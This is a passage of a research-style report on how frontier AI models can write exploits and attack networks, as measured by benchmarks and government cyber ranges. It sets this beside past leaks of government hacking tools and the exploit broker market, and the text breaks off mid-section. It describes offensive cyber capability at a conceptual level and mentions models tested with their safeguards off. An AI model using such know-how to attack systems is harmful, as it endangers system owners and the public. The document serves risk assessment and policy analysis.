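# Proliferation risk from frontier AI labs competing on offensive cyber capability

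## Exploits, hacking tools and the AI models that can write them

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to enter computer systems and act inside them without their owners' permission. It has traditionally depended on a few skilled people and the tools they wrote, and intelligence agencies, commercial dealers and criminals have all competed for both. Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies now train general-purpose models that do a growing share of this work. The models search code for mistakes and write attacks that exploit them, and the strongest can carry an attack through a whole network. Proliferation risk, a term from arms control, is the risk that this capability reaches people its makers did not intend to have it.

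### From a flaw to a tool

Nearly all software contains mistakes, and some of these are security flaws. For example, a program that never checks the length of an input may let an outsider overwrite part of its memory. A flaw does no damage by itself, but an exploit, which is code or a technique, uses it to make a system do what its owner did not allow. Writing an exploit can take far more skill than finding the flaw.

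*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes writing an exploit as a ladder, using as its example V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs. The attacker first gets the faulty code to run, then makes it misbehave, usually by crashing. Code that does this is called a proof of concept, and it shows little more than that the flaw is real. The attacker then has to turn the uncontrolled crash into primitives, which are small controlled operations such as reading or writing a chosen place in memory. In V8, these operations at first work only inside a sandbox, a closed-off region that holds a web page's own objects. An attacker who gets out of the sandbox can read and write throughout the program's memory. The last step is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker makes the program run any instructions they choose.

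Even then, the attacker may control very little. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic researchers, likens code execution in V8 to control of one browser tab. Taking over the whole phone or laptop requires further exploits to get past its other defences. Several exploits used in sequence this way form an exploit chain. A flaw that looks trivial alone can therefore matter if it provides a step that a chain needs.

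An exploit chain that works for its author still needs packaging before it becomes a tool for others. Packaging adds a means of delivery, software that stays on the machine afterwards, and controls simple enough for an operator who could not have written any of it. The exploits must also be reliable. Cheng and colleagues note that attackers often get only one attempt, so stability is often critical in exploits that people buy and sell. Once somebody has done this work, people who obtain the file can use the exploits without the author's skill.

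Patches limit the useful life of such a tool. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know of or has not yet fixed, or an exploit for such a flaw. When the maker releases a fix, the exploit loses its value only on the machines that install it. The time between the release of a fix and its installation on a given machine is called the patch gap. During this gap, attackers can locate the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. A model that can write exploits but never finds a new flaw is therefore still dangerous, because it can turn published fixes into attacks before slower organisations have installed them.

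### What a frontier lab holds

Four things could spread from a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models), and each would give an outsider something different.

The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without permission, and the developer cannot monitor its use or recall the copy. Access to a model running on the developer's service gives the user less control. Most of the strongest systems are closed models, which outsiders can use only through such a service, so the developer can refuse requests, monitor accounts and close them. Someone who obtains access under false pretences can still make real use of the model until the developer notices.

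A list of unpatched flaws that the model has already found, with or without exploits, is useful even to a hacker who has no AI model. Like a conventional hacking tool, it loses value as makers issue fixes and users install them. The know-how to train another such model takes the longest of the four to put to use, since it requires chips, data and staff. It also yields the most in the end, because its holder can go on to build better models. Weights and know-how differ most from a conventional hacking tool, because a model can look for new exploits as patches make the old ones useless.

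A leak is the unauthorised transfer of a tool, a model or knowledge to an outsider, by theft, sale or accident. Diffusion is the spread of a capability by any route, including leaks, independent development and public release. Better security at the leading lab does not stop a competitor from developing the same capability independently. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, put the best open-weight model only 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability. Anyone may download, run and modify an open-weight model's weights. Cheng and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they expected models at the level of Anthropic's strongest system at the time to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

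### How evaluators test for it

Most public claims about these models are based on a few tests, which differ in the task and in how well the target is defended.

AISI's narrow cyber tasks are the simplest. In each, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target, using skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) or attacking websites. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute rates each task by the time a human expert would need, which it measured for more than a third of the tasks and took from experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's success rate across tasks of different lengths to calculate a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a given probability, usually 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, had a horizon of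 16 minutes. The institute caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), which keeps results comparable over the years but understates what recent models can do.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which evaluators test whether a model can carry out a full attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the range that comes up most often, "The Last Ones", as a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The network is small and weakly defended, its builders planted a route through it, and the model begins with a foothold inside. Nobody watches for the intruder or responds, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. A completed run is therefore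 good evidence of what a model can do to neglected networks, but not to well-guarded ones.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into an exploit, but not whether it could have found the flaw itself. Lee and Brumley collected 41 flaws in V8, all since patched. The model receives the vulnerable code and the fix, as an attacker would during the patch gap, and the normal protections stay on. A program then checks which of 16 capabilities the model has demonstrated, in five tiers that run from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution. It uses fresh random values each time so that a model cannot pass by printing an expected answer. Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any one of these flaws, which gives some idea of what the top tier is worth.

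### The April 2026 models

Models improved at this work throughout 2025, and *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, singles out Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as a notable jump. A larger jump came on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Citing the model's hacking ability, Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human help, and had linked several flaws into working exploit chains. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public the same month.

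ExploitBench shows a wide gap between Mythos Preview and publicly deployed models against a hardened target. Mythos Preview reached arbitrary code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws in the main test, and on 21 once Cheng and colleagues added runs in which the test software prompted the model to use its full budget. The eight publicly deployed models that Lee and Brumley tested could nearly always reach the faulty code and often crashed the program, but they generally failed to get past the sandbox. Only GPT-5.5 got past it, on a single flaw, and it achieved full code execution there only when it ran inside OpenAI's own command-line software.

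One of Mythos Preview's exploits worked almost every time, while the public exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time. It used a cleaner approach that Lee had privately discussed with the writer of one of the public exploits, and that the two had dismissed as too complex. The exploit's reliability makes it something an operator would pay for, rather than just a demonstration.

The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is smaller on a second benchmark, ExploitGym. It contains 898 real flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs, and its baseline version turns off the main protections. Cheng and colleagues report that, within two hours per task, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of the intended flaws, GPT-5.5 for 120 and Opus 4.6 for 15. Plausibly, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were similarly good at the basics, and Mythos Preview's lead came from defeating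 modern defences.

The models were also closer together on AISI's ranges, at least at first. The first version of Mythos Preview that the institute tested was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the range's 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 later matched its 3 in 10 success rate. By then Anthropic had supplied a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. A lab's capability can evidently change between saved versions of the same model, without a new product release.

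Sceptics pointed out that Anthropic stood to gain from making its announcement dramatic. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review by an independent research group, separated two claims that the publicity had treated as one. To measure how well models exploit flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. It put Mythos Preview roughly 7 months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead.

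It was unclear how much Mythos Preview improved the discovery of flaws in practice. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in model usage to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that AI scanners had already examined. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mostly improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. The exploitation result matters more for proliferation, because a shortage of human skill had been the main obstacle to turning a known flaw into a working attack.

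### The pace, and the newest measurement

AISI has twice estimated how quickly time horizons on its narrow tasks are growing. In November 2025 it put the doubling time at eight months, which its *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents as an upper bound. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, based on growth since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Time horizons would grow by a factor of 2.8 a year at the older rate and 5.9 at the newer one.

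Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. It is hard to say by how much, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and the tests had no longer tasks. In May 2026 AISI declined to say whether the two models marked a faster trend or a single leap. Its estimates for long tasks also depend on those same six, for which it has few human timings. Other groups have estimated similar doubling times, however. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimated 5.7 months for the period since 2024, in a study covered by The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Data on general software tasks from the research non-profit METR imply 4.2 months.

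The newest measurement, from 1 December 2026, uses a range that AISI built because the old ones had become too easy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no planted way in. AISI spent five months building it and expected it to last. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, solved it in all 12 runs, and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time. The successful models received only the objective. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

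*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the test's limits. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but, like the earlier ranges, no security team. It was small, with no cloud services or real users, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking through the outer ones. These conditions made the attack substantially easier, but they hardly explain the rise from 3 successes in 10 on a weak network in April to 12 in 12 on a hardened one in November.

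Tests on real products give a more mixed picture. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security lab Irregular, reports that the model succeeded on 39% of Irregular's "Hard" challenges, which use actual software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It succeeded on none in the "Elite" tier above. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Socket also describes OpenAI's own assessment, in which the same model found new flaws in operating systems and within 12 hours wrote a working exploit against a hardened kernel, the core of an operating system. OpenAI reserves its highest risk rating, "Critical", for models that can develop zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems unaided, or can plan and execute a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level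 goal. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch in November, and AISI considers that its results support the rating for both Astra models.

AISI ran Zero Energy with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so its figures are closer to what someone who holds the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra could do, running the model without OpenAI's filters or monitoring. They do not measure what an ordinary customer can do with the safeguards on.

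## Government hacking tools that leaked

Intelligence agencies kept private collections of exploits long before AI models could write them. Between August 2016 and April 2017, parts of two American agencies' collections became public, and security firms later found that Chinese groups had been using copies of American tools before those leaks. These cases involve finished tools, so they are better evidence about a lab's list of unpatched flaws and exploits than about its model weights.

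### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put hacking tools online and invited bids for the rest. Researchers traced the tools to a hacking team they call the Equation Group and believe to be part of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The first files contained exploits for firewalls and other equipment from Cisco, Juniper, Fortinet and the Chinese firm Topsec. Fortune (2016) reported that the most recent files appeared to date from 2013, and that the code names were consistent with NSA programmes in documents that former contractor Edward Snowden had leaked.

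Nobody has shown publicly how the group obtained the files. A second Fortune (2016) story reported that the officials heading the FBI-led inquiry had discounted both a leak by an insider like Snowden and a hack of NSA headquarters. Schneier (2017), in *Who is Publishing NSA and CIA Secrets, and Why?*, considered whether the files came from the hoard of Harold Martin, who was by then in prison, or from a separate loss of hacking tools that investigators discovered in the summer of 2015. Schneier thought Martin was the simplest explanation, although the contents of the files suggested someone with a different kind of access.

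The most damaging tool in the collection was EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. It let an attacker take over a machine across a network without the user doing anything. The NSA had reportedly used it for five years, and International Business Times UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* quotes a former official who called the intelligence it yielded "unreal". Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017), drawing on the Washington Post, reports that NSA officials worried about the havoc EternalBlue would cause if it leaked and discussed whether to tell Microsoft about the flaw. The agency kept the flaw secret until it learned of the theft.

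On 8 January 2017 the Shadow Brokers published a list of their files, which showed that they had EternalBlue and several related exploits. NSA officials warned Microsoft at some point before the March patch, according to the Washington Post account summarised in Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers leak, NSA reported critical flaw to Microsoft*. Microsoft cancelled its February security updates and merged them into March's. On 14 March it issued MS17-010, a patch that fixed the flaws behind EternalBlue and three other exploits in the collection.

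At the time, outsiders had to infer that the NSA had warned Microsoft. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) pointed out that the March updates credited many people for finding flaws, but named nobody for MS17-010. Microsoft told reporters in April that only reporters had contacted it about the released material. The national security blog emptywheel (2017) thought that wording did not entirely rule out a warning, and calculated that the NSA had at least 96 days to warn the company between the January list and the release.

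The Shadow Brokers published the Windows tools on 14 April, a month after the patch. They pointed out that gap in a May message that emptywheel (2017) reproduces. The release included EternalBlue and the backdoor DoublePulsar, which an exploit installs so the attacker can load more software onto the machine. It also included FuzzBunch, a framework for managing the tools, so the exploits came already packaged for other operators.

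Microsoft's engineers checked twelve of the exploits the same day. Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) lists nine that earlier updates had fixed, one of them in 2008, and three that worked only on products the company no longer supported. In *The Story of Jian* (2021), a study by the security firm Check Point, Itkin and Cohen reported another zero-day in the release that was not on Microsoft's list. Microsoft had fixed it in May 2017, but they could find no public identifier for it. The exploit had been on the code-sharing site GitHub for four years, apparently without anyone mentioning it in print.

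### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry began to spread on 12 May 2017, four weeks after the release. It encrypted a machine's files, demanded payment in Bitcoin, and used EternalBlue to copy itself to other machines. It appeared first in Britain and Spain, then disabled computers in hospitals, businesses and government offices. In early press coverage, Fortune (2017) cited reports of more than 200,000 locked computers, and a second Fortune (2017) story put the number of countries at 150 or more. The outbreak ended by luck when a researcher found a "kill switch", a web domain that stopped the spread once it was online (International Business Times, *WannaCrypt Ransomware Windows Patch*). The US government later blamed North Korea for the attack.

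NotPetya followed in June, spreading from the servers of a Ukrainian software firm to more than 60 other countries. The British and American governments attributed it to the Russian military in February 2018, and in October 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russians whom they described as current or former intelligence officers. Russia denied responsibility. The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million and ports closed around the world, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The drug company Merck had to stop production and, the Council on Foreign Relations reports, borrowed HPV vaccine from the US national emergency stockpile.

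The damage estimates for both attacks are uncertain. Itkin and Cohen put WannaCry's damage at hundreds of millions of dollars. Tom Johansmeyer, a cyber insurance researcher writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, attributes about $40 billion in inflation-adjusted losses to three state cyber operations. He assigns half of that to a 2002 attack called Yaha and the other half to WannaCry and NotPetya combined. Even after a generous allowance for NotPetya, that leaves several billion dollars for WannaCry.

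The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage is $10 billion. That figure originated with the White House, though its 2018 statement said only "billions of dollars". Johansmeyer found no database or study that collects the losses. He added up what companies, insurers and Ukraine had reported and reached $4.9 billion, assuming that victims who published no figure had lost little. Figures for single companies also vary. Merck's loss is $260 million in the company's own disclosure, which was presumably net of insurance, $870 million in a press tally, and about $1.7 billion in insurance data. FedEx first reported $300 million, and later accounts give $400 million or $1 billion.

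Indirect losses might raise the total. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, traced the disruption from the companies that NotPetya hit to their customers and found that the knock-on effects amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. The study's first version put customers' losses at $15 billion, according to *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* (Roland, 2020). The $10 billion figure could therefore be twice the right number if one counts only documented losses, or less than half of it if one includes losses along supply chains.

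The dollar estimates of NotPetya's damage are dominated by large Western companies that file accounts and insurance claims, so they are a poor measure of how badly the attack disrupted Ukraine. The security firm ESET put 80% of the damage in Ukraine, while Johansmeyer's estimate for Ukraine, at most $560 million, is under 6% of the $10 billion. ESET's figure probably reflects infected machines, since Johansmeyer cites ESET for a similar share of infections.

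### Why a patched flaw still did so much harm

Microsoft had fixed the flaw 59 days before WannaCry and more than three months before NotPetya. Both attacks relied on computers that had not installed the fix. Two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, acknowledged in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* that many computers were still vulnerable two months after the fix, and that updates can be a serious practical problem for customers with complex systems. A hospital, for example, may have to check that an update will not break the software that runs its equipment.

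Some machines had no patch to install because Microsoft had stopped supporting their operating systems. According to Trend Micro, the company issued a limited version of MS17-010 for Windows XP and other retired systems only in response to WannaCry. A month earlier, on 15 April, the US government's computer emergency team had reminded administrators that unsupported software was at particular risk (CISA, *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits*, 2017).

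Secrecy may also have slowed the response. Goodin reports that the NSA officials who warned Microsoft failed to tell the outside world how severe the flaw was. In March, administrators had little reason to install this update before others. Secrecy can explain only the first month of delay, because from 14 April anyone who followed security news knew that working exploits were public.

NotPetya could also spread using Mimikatz, a tool that recovers passwords from a computer's memory, which let it take credentials from one machine and log in to others. SmarterMSP, a trade publication, notes that this put even patched machines in danger. A company that had updated nearly all its computers could still lose most of them through one it had missed. The NSA leak does not account for all of NotPetya's damage, because the attackers could have done some of it with Mimikatz alone.

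### Vault 7

On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had obtained hacking tools from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which it published in instalments under the name Vault 7. According to Fortune (2024), the files showed how the agency hacked Apple and Android phones and tried to turn internet-connected televisions into listening devices. The source was Joshua Schulte, a CIA software engineer. Nextgov's *Ex-CIA officer and WikiLeaks source sentenced to 40 years for largest breach* (2024) reports that he abused his administrator privileges and secretly sent the files out in 2016.

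The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) estimates that the leaker took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. The task force could not be more precise because the hacking unit's development network did not monitor what its users did. Users also shared administrator passwords, faced no effective limits on copying files to removable drives, and had indefinite access to old data. Most of the sensitive tools were open to everyone on the network. The task force called day-to-day security "woefully lax" and blamed a rush to build tools at the expense of protecting them.

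The network had nevertheless passed the agency's security certification and met every requirement in force at the time. The CIA had protected its ordinary office systems much better, but had let the teams that ran specialised systems largely oversee their own security so that they could work faster. The task force also found that managers had failed to act together on warning signs about people with access. The unit had no plan to limit the damage if its tools became public.

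A folder called Gold held the final versions of the tools and their source code. The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have this folder, because it was better protected than the rest of the network, it was several terabytes in size, and WikiLeaks had published older material when newer versions would have been easier to exploit. This is modest evidence that separating the most valuable files can limit a theft by an insider, even on a badly run network. Model weights are also large files, which might give them some protection.

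The jury at Schulte's first trial could not agree on the most serious charges, but he was found guilty in two further trials, in 2022 and 2023. In February 2024 Judge Jesse Furman sentenced him to 40 years, a term that also covers possession of child sexual abuse images. RCFP's *A record sentence in the ‘Vault 7’ leak case* describes it as the longest sentence to date for disclosing national defence information outside traditional spying. According to the US attorney, Schulte wanted revenge for the CIA's response to his earlier security breaches, whereas the insider at the defence contractor Trenchant sold exploits for money.

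The known damage was mainly to the CIA. In *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*, Schneier quotes a Washington Post report that the agency had to shut down some intelligence operations and that foreign adversaries learned its techniques. No outbreak on the scale of WannaCry followed. By the time of the CIA's review, WikiLeaks had released manuals, training guides and limited source code, whereas the Shadow Brokers had released ready-to-run tools.

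### Tools that rivals copied from use

A tool can also spread without a leak. To use an exploit, its owner has to send it to the victim's computer, and the victim or anyone watching the network may be able to record it.

Symantec's *Buckeye*, published in May 2019, describes a probable case of this kind. Buckeye is an espionage group that others call APT3 and link to China. On 31 March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers released the DoublePulsar backdoor, Buckeye used a variant of it against a target in Hong Kong, and an hour later attacked an educational institution in Belgium. It delivered the backdoor with its own tool, which Symantec named Bemstour and which combined two zero-days. The NSA's EternalRomance exploit also used one of these flaws. The other, which Symantec discovered and reported to Microsoft in September 2018, does not appear in the NSA's version. Buckeye had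 therefore improved on what it copied, and within six months it had a version that worked on newer 64-bit systems.

Symantec was sure that Buckeye had Equation Group tools before the leak, but much less sure how it got them. Symantec suggested as "one possibility" that Buckeye had rebuilt them from captured network traffic, perhaps after observing an Equation Group attack. This explanation fits the evidence that Buckeye never used the FuzzBunch framework, which suggests that it had only a few of the tools, and that its version of DoublePulsar differed from the one that later leaked. Based on the technical evidence, Symantec considered it less likely that the tools came from a poorly secured Equation Group server or a rogue insider. Itkin and Cohen later described the network-traffic explanation as a consensus that included Symantec, which is a stronger claim than Symantec made.

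The evidence for copying is stronger in the case Itkin and Cohen investigated themselves. In March 2017 Microsoft patched a Windows zero-day that it attributed to APT31, another Chinese group. The exploit, which Itkin and Cohen call Jian, gives full control of a machine to an attacker who is already inside it. They compared it with EpMe, an Equation Group exploit from 2013 that was among the Shadow Brokers' files. The two exploits arranged their data in memory in the same way and shared arbitrary constants unrelated to the flaw, including a two-character string that means nothing in Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

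Jian's mistakes made it clear that it was copied from EpMe. Jian contained code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. That code made sense in the NSA's toolkit, because EpMe shared a component with a different exploit that did work on Windows 2000. Jian's developers had also only partly renumbered some values, which broke part of the program, and had mislabelled the flaw as an "overflow". These mistakes suggest that they were adapting code they did not fully understand. Itkin and Cohen concluded firmly that EpMe was the original, and that APT31 had the actual files in both 32-bit and 64-bit versions by 2014.

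The researchers could not say how APT31 got the files. It might have captured them during an American operation against a Chinese target, or during one on a third party's network that APT31 was also watching. It might also have stolen them from the Equation Group's own infrastructure, which would make this a leak. The claim that Jian's users attacked Americans is also tentative. It rests mainly on a report of the exploit by the US defence company Lockheed Martin, which caught it.

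An exploit written by an AI model would be exposed in the same way whenever someone used it. A rival who captured it would have the exploit and might learn some technique from it, but would not have the model that wrote it.

### The dispute over stockpiling

After WannaCry, a long-running argument about governments keeping software flaws secret became a public dispute. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for stockpiling the flaws. He wrote that exploits in government hands had repeatedly leaked and caused widespread damage, and compared this to the US military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen. He wanted a "Digital Geneva Convention" that would require governments to report flaws to software makers and forbid them to stockpile, sell or exploit them. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw, but Techdirt argued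 that the NSA had engaged in it only once the agency could no longer prevent the release of its hacking tools.

In the NSA's defense, Microsoft knew of the flaw in time to fix it, and customers who installed the fix promptly were safe from WannaCry. Microsoft also had an interest in directing attention to the NSA, since it had written the faulty code and had left Windows XP without a public fix until the attack, though Smith accepted that technology companies have the first responsibility for such problems. The NSA's secrecy also gave it five years of intelligence that it evidently valued highly.

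Slow patching does not fully excuse the NSA, though. If the agency did use EternalBlue for five years, it could have reported the flaw in 2012 or 2013, when Microsoft still supported Windows XP. XP users would then have received the fix as a normal update, and everyone else would have had years to install it instead of two months. Some would still have failed to install it, but probably far fewer.

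Defenders of stockpiling also argue that most hoarded flaws never leak, and that disclosing a flaw gains little if nobody else would have found it, so rediscovery rates matter. The first claim may well be true, but the number of leaks is a poor measure of the risk when a single exploit can contribute to two global outbreaks. The argument also leaves out the risk of capture, which applies to flaws that an agency uses but not to those it only stores. APT31 used EpMe's flaw for at least two years, and Buckeye used EternalRomance's for about a year, while Microsoft did not know that either needed fixing.

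I think the case for disclosure is therefore strongest for flaws like the one EternalBlue exploited, which let an attack spread by itself through very widely used software. It is weaker for flaws like the one EpMe exploited, which help only an attacker who already has access to the computer.

### Delay, scale and who was harmed

Once the tools were public, criminals and states were using them on a large scale within weeks. Private acquisition took much longer to discover. The CIA learned of its loss after about a year, and only because WikiLeaks announced it. The task force admitted that if Schulte had given the files to a foreign state instead, the agency might still not have known. Three years passed between Buckeye's first known use of the American tools and Symantec's report, and more than six between the earliest date in Jian's code and Check Point's report. These are only the cases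 that somebody noticed, so the absence of a reported theft is weak evidence that none has happened, whether at an intelligence agency or at an AI lab with similar monitoring.

The scale of the harm depended heavily on who had the tools. Symantec found a group using Bemstour against targets in Hong Kong, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam, apparently to steal information. Eric Chien, a security director at the company, told CBS News he was surprised the group had gone unnoticed for so long. Spies have good reason to use a valuable exploit sparingly, because each use risks exposing it. The exploit used in WannaCry and NotPetya was already public and quickly losing value, so the attackers had no such reason to hold back.

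Johansmeyer argues that even NotPetya did little lasting economic damage. Maersk's loss was about 1% of its annual revenue, and he thinks the world easily absorbed the $10 billion in total losses. That may be right for the world economy and for a company of Maersk's size, but we can infer little from it about smaller victims. Crosignani and colleagues found that customers with fewer alternative suppliers had larger losses. Many of these companies could have been harmed without having a single infected computer, and patching their own machines would not have protected them.

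## Exploit brokers and insiders who sell

The Shadow Brokers tried to auction the NSA's tools before giving them away. Sellers with better contacts use exploit brokers, firms that buy exploits from the people who find them and resell them, usually to governments. The NSA is also a buyer, and its 2013 budget set aside $25.1 million for software flaws, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of court records, leaked contracts and press reports. Between 2022 and 2025, a senior manager at one of the American government's suppliers sold his employer's exploits to a Russian broker.

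### From offer to resale

Buyers rarely pay for a flaw alone. In *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Ellis (2026) distinguishes four things that people sell: the flaw, a primitive built on it, a complete exploit chain, and access to a particular target's phone or mailbox. Brokers advertise million-dollar prices mostly for complete chains that work remotely, without any action by the victim. A seller with only one part of such a chain can expect much less.

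A finder can also sell directly to a government. The security researcher Charlie Miller described in 2007 how he had sold a Linux kernel exploit this way. One American agency offered him $10,000. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and later paid $50,000 without that condition. When offers vary this much, a finder working alone has little idea of the going rate, which helps explain why many pay a broker's commission.

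Neither the finder nor the buyer of an exploit wants to go first, because a finder who hands over the code before payment may have nothing left to sell, and a buyer who pays first may receive something that does not work. Ellis summarises the terms that Maor Shwartz, founder of the brokerage Q-recon, explained at a conference in 2019. The buyer paid no advance and had about 14 days to test the exploit. It then paid part of the price, and the rest over three to six months. Q-recon's commission was 15% on sales to governments and 17% on sales to companies.

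Paying for an exploit in instalments can protect the buyer against a patch. In 2013 the Italian spyware company Hacking Team agreed to pay Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian finder, $45,000 for an exploit for Adobe's Flash player, with half paid at first and the rest in two monthly instalments. If later payments under such a contract depend on the exploit still working, a patch in the first month costs the finder $22,500. Finders can also earn extra by repairing an exploit after an update breaks it. Ellis argues that on well-defended phones and browsers, the cost of this upkeep exceeds the original cost of discovery and development within 12 to 18 months.

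In an exclusive sale, the finder promises not to sell the exploit to anyone else. Toropov sold Hacking Team three Flash exploits without exclusivity for $39,000 to $45,000 each. Hacking Team paid the American broker Netragard $80,500, down from an asking price of $100,000, for exclusive rights to an Adobe Reader exploit. Because the exploits target different programs, the price gap is only a rough guide to what exclusivity is worth. Buyers have no good way to check the promise, because a seller can keep a copy and a second sale may go unnoticed until someone catches the exploit in use.

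Brokers may resell one exploit several times, and spyware companies spread the cost of one exploit chain over many government customers. Some suppliers are much more selective about their customers. Mark Dowd co-founded Azimuth Security, an Australian firm that sold the FBI a way into a terrorist's iPhone for $900,000 in 2016. Dowd recalled in an interview, as paraphrased by Ellis, that the firm accepted new customers only if existing ones vouched for them. It vetted even agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

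### Published prices

Zerodium, founded by former managers of the French exploit firm Vupen, published the first public price list for exploits in November 2015. Offers for phone exploits have risen steeply since. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, attributes the rise partly to demand and partly to better phone defences.

Brokers can outbid software makers' reward schemes because they do not tell the maker about the flaw, so the exploit keeps working. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that Google's record reward is $605,000, paid in 2022 for a chain of five Android flaws. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offers up to $5 million for an Android chain. Exploits for less protected equipment sell for less. Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* examined old price data from the Nvwa Project, a defunct Chinese programme, and found that flaws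 in devices at the edge of a network were much cheaper than exploits for the computers and phones behind them.

In September 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero raised its top offer for phone exploits to $20 million. SecurityWeek compared this with far lower maximums at Zerodium and Crowdfense, but Operation Zero's owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, thought both rivals were probably paying more than their outdated price lists showed.

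| Broker | Highest advertised offers | Position in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zerodium | iPhone: $500,000 in November 2015 (briefly $1 million), $1.5 million in September 2016. Any exploit: $2.5 million by 2023 | Unclear | *Confirmed Historical Prices*; SecurityWeek |
| Crowdfense | $3 million in 2018. In 2024: $7 million for iPhone, $5 million for Android, $8 million for WhatsApp or iMessage | Buying, with the same iPhone and Android offers | Red Hot Cyber; ForkLog |
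| Operation Zero | $20 million for some phone exploits, September 2023 | Under US sanctions since February | SecurityWeek |

These figures are advertised maximums, and *Confirmed Historical Prices* estimates that brokers have usually paid 30% to 70% of them. Zelenyuk's remark implies that the prices on an old list can also be too low. Reliable figures for completed sales come mainly from leaks and court cases, often years afterwards. The FBI's payment to Azimuth, for example, became public only in 2021.

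### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

L3Harris, an American defence contractor, bought Azimuth and another Australian firm, Linchpin Labs, in 2018 and merged them into a unit, Trenchant, which develops exploits for the American government and its allies. Peter Williams had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's equivalent of the NSA, and joined one of Trenchant's predecessors in 2016. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, a newsletter account that draws on court documents, reports that he had "super user" access to Trenchant's secure network, which let him see all its data, activity and logs.

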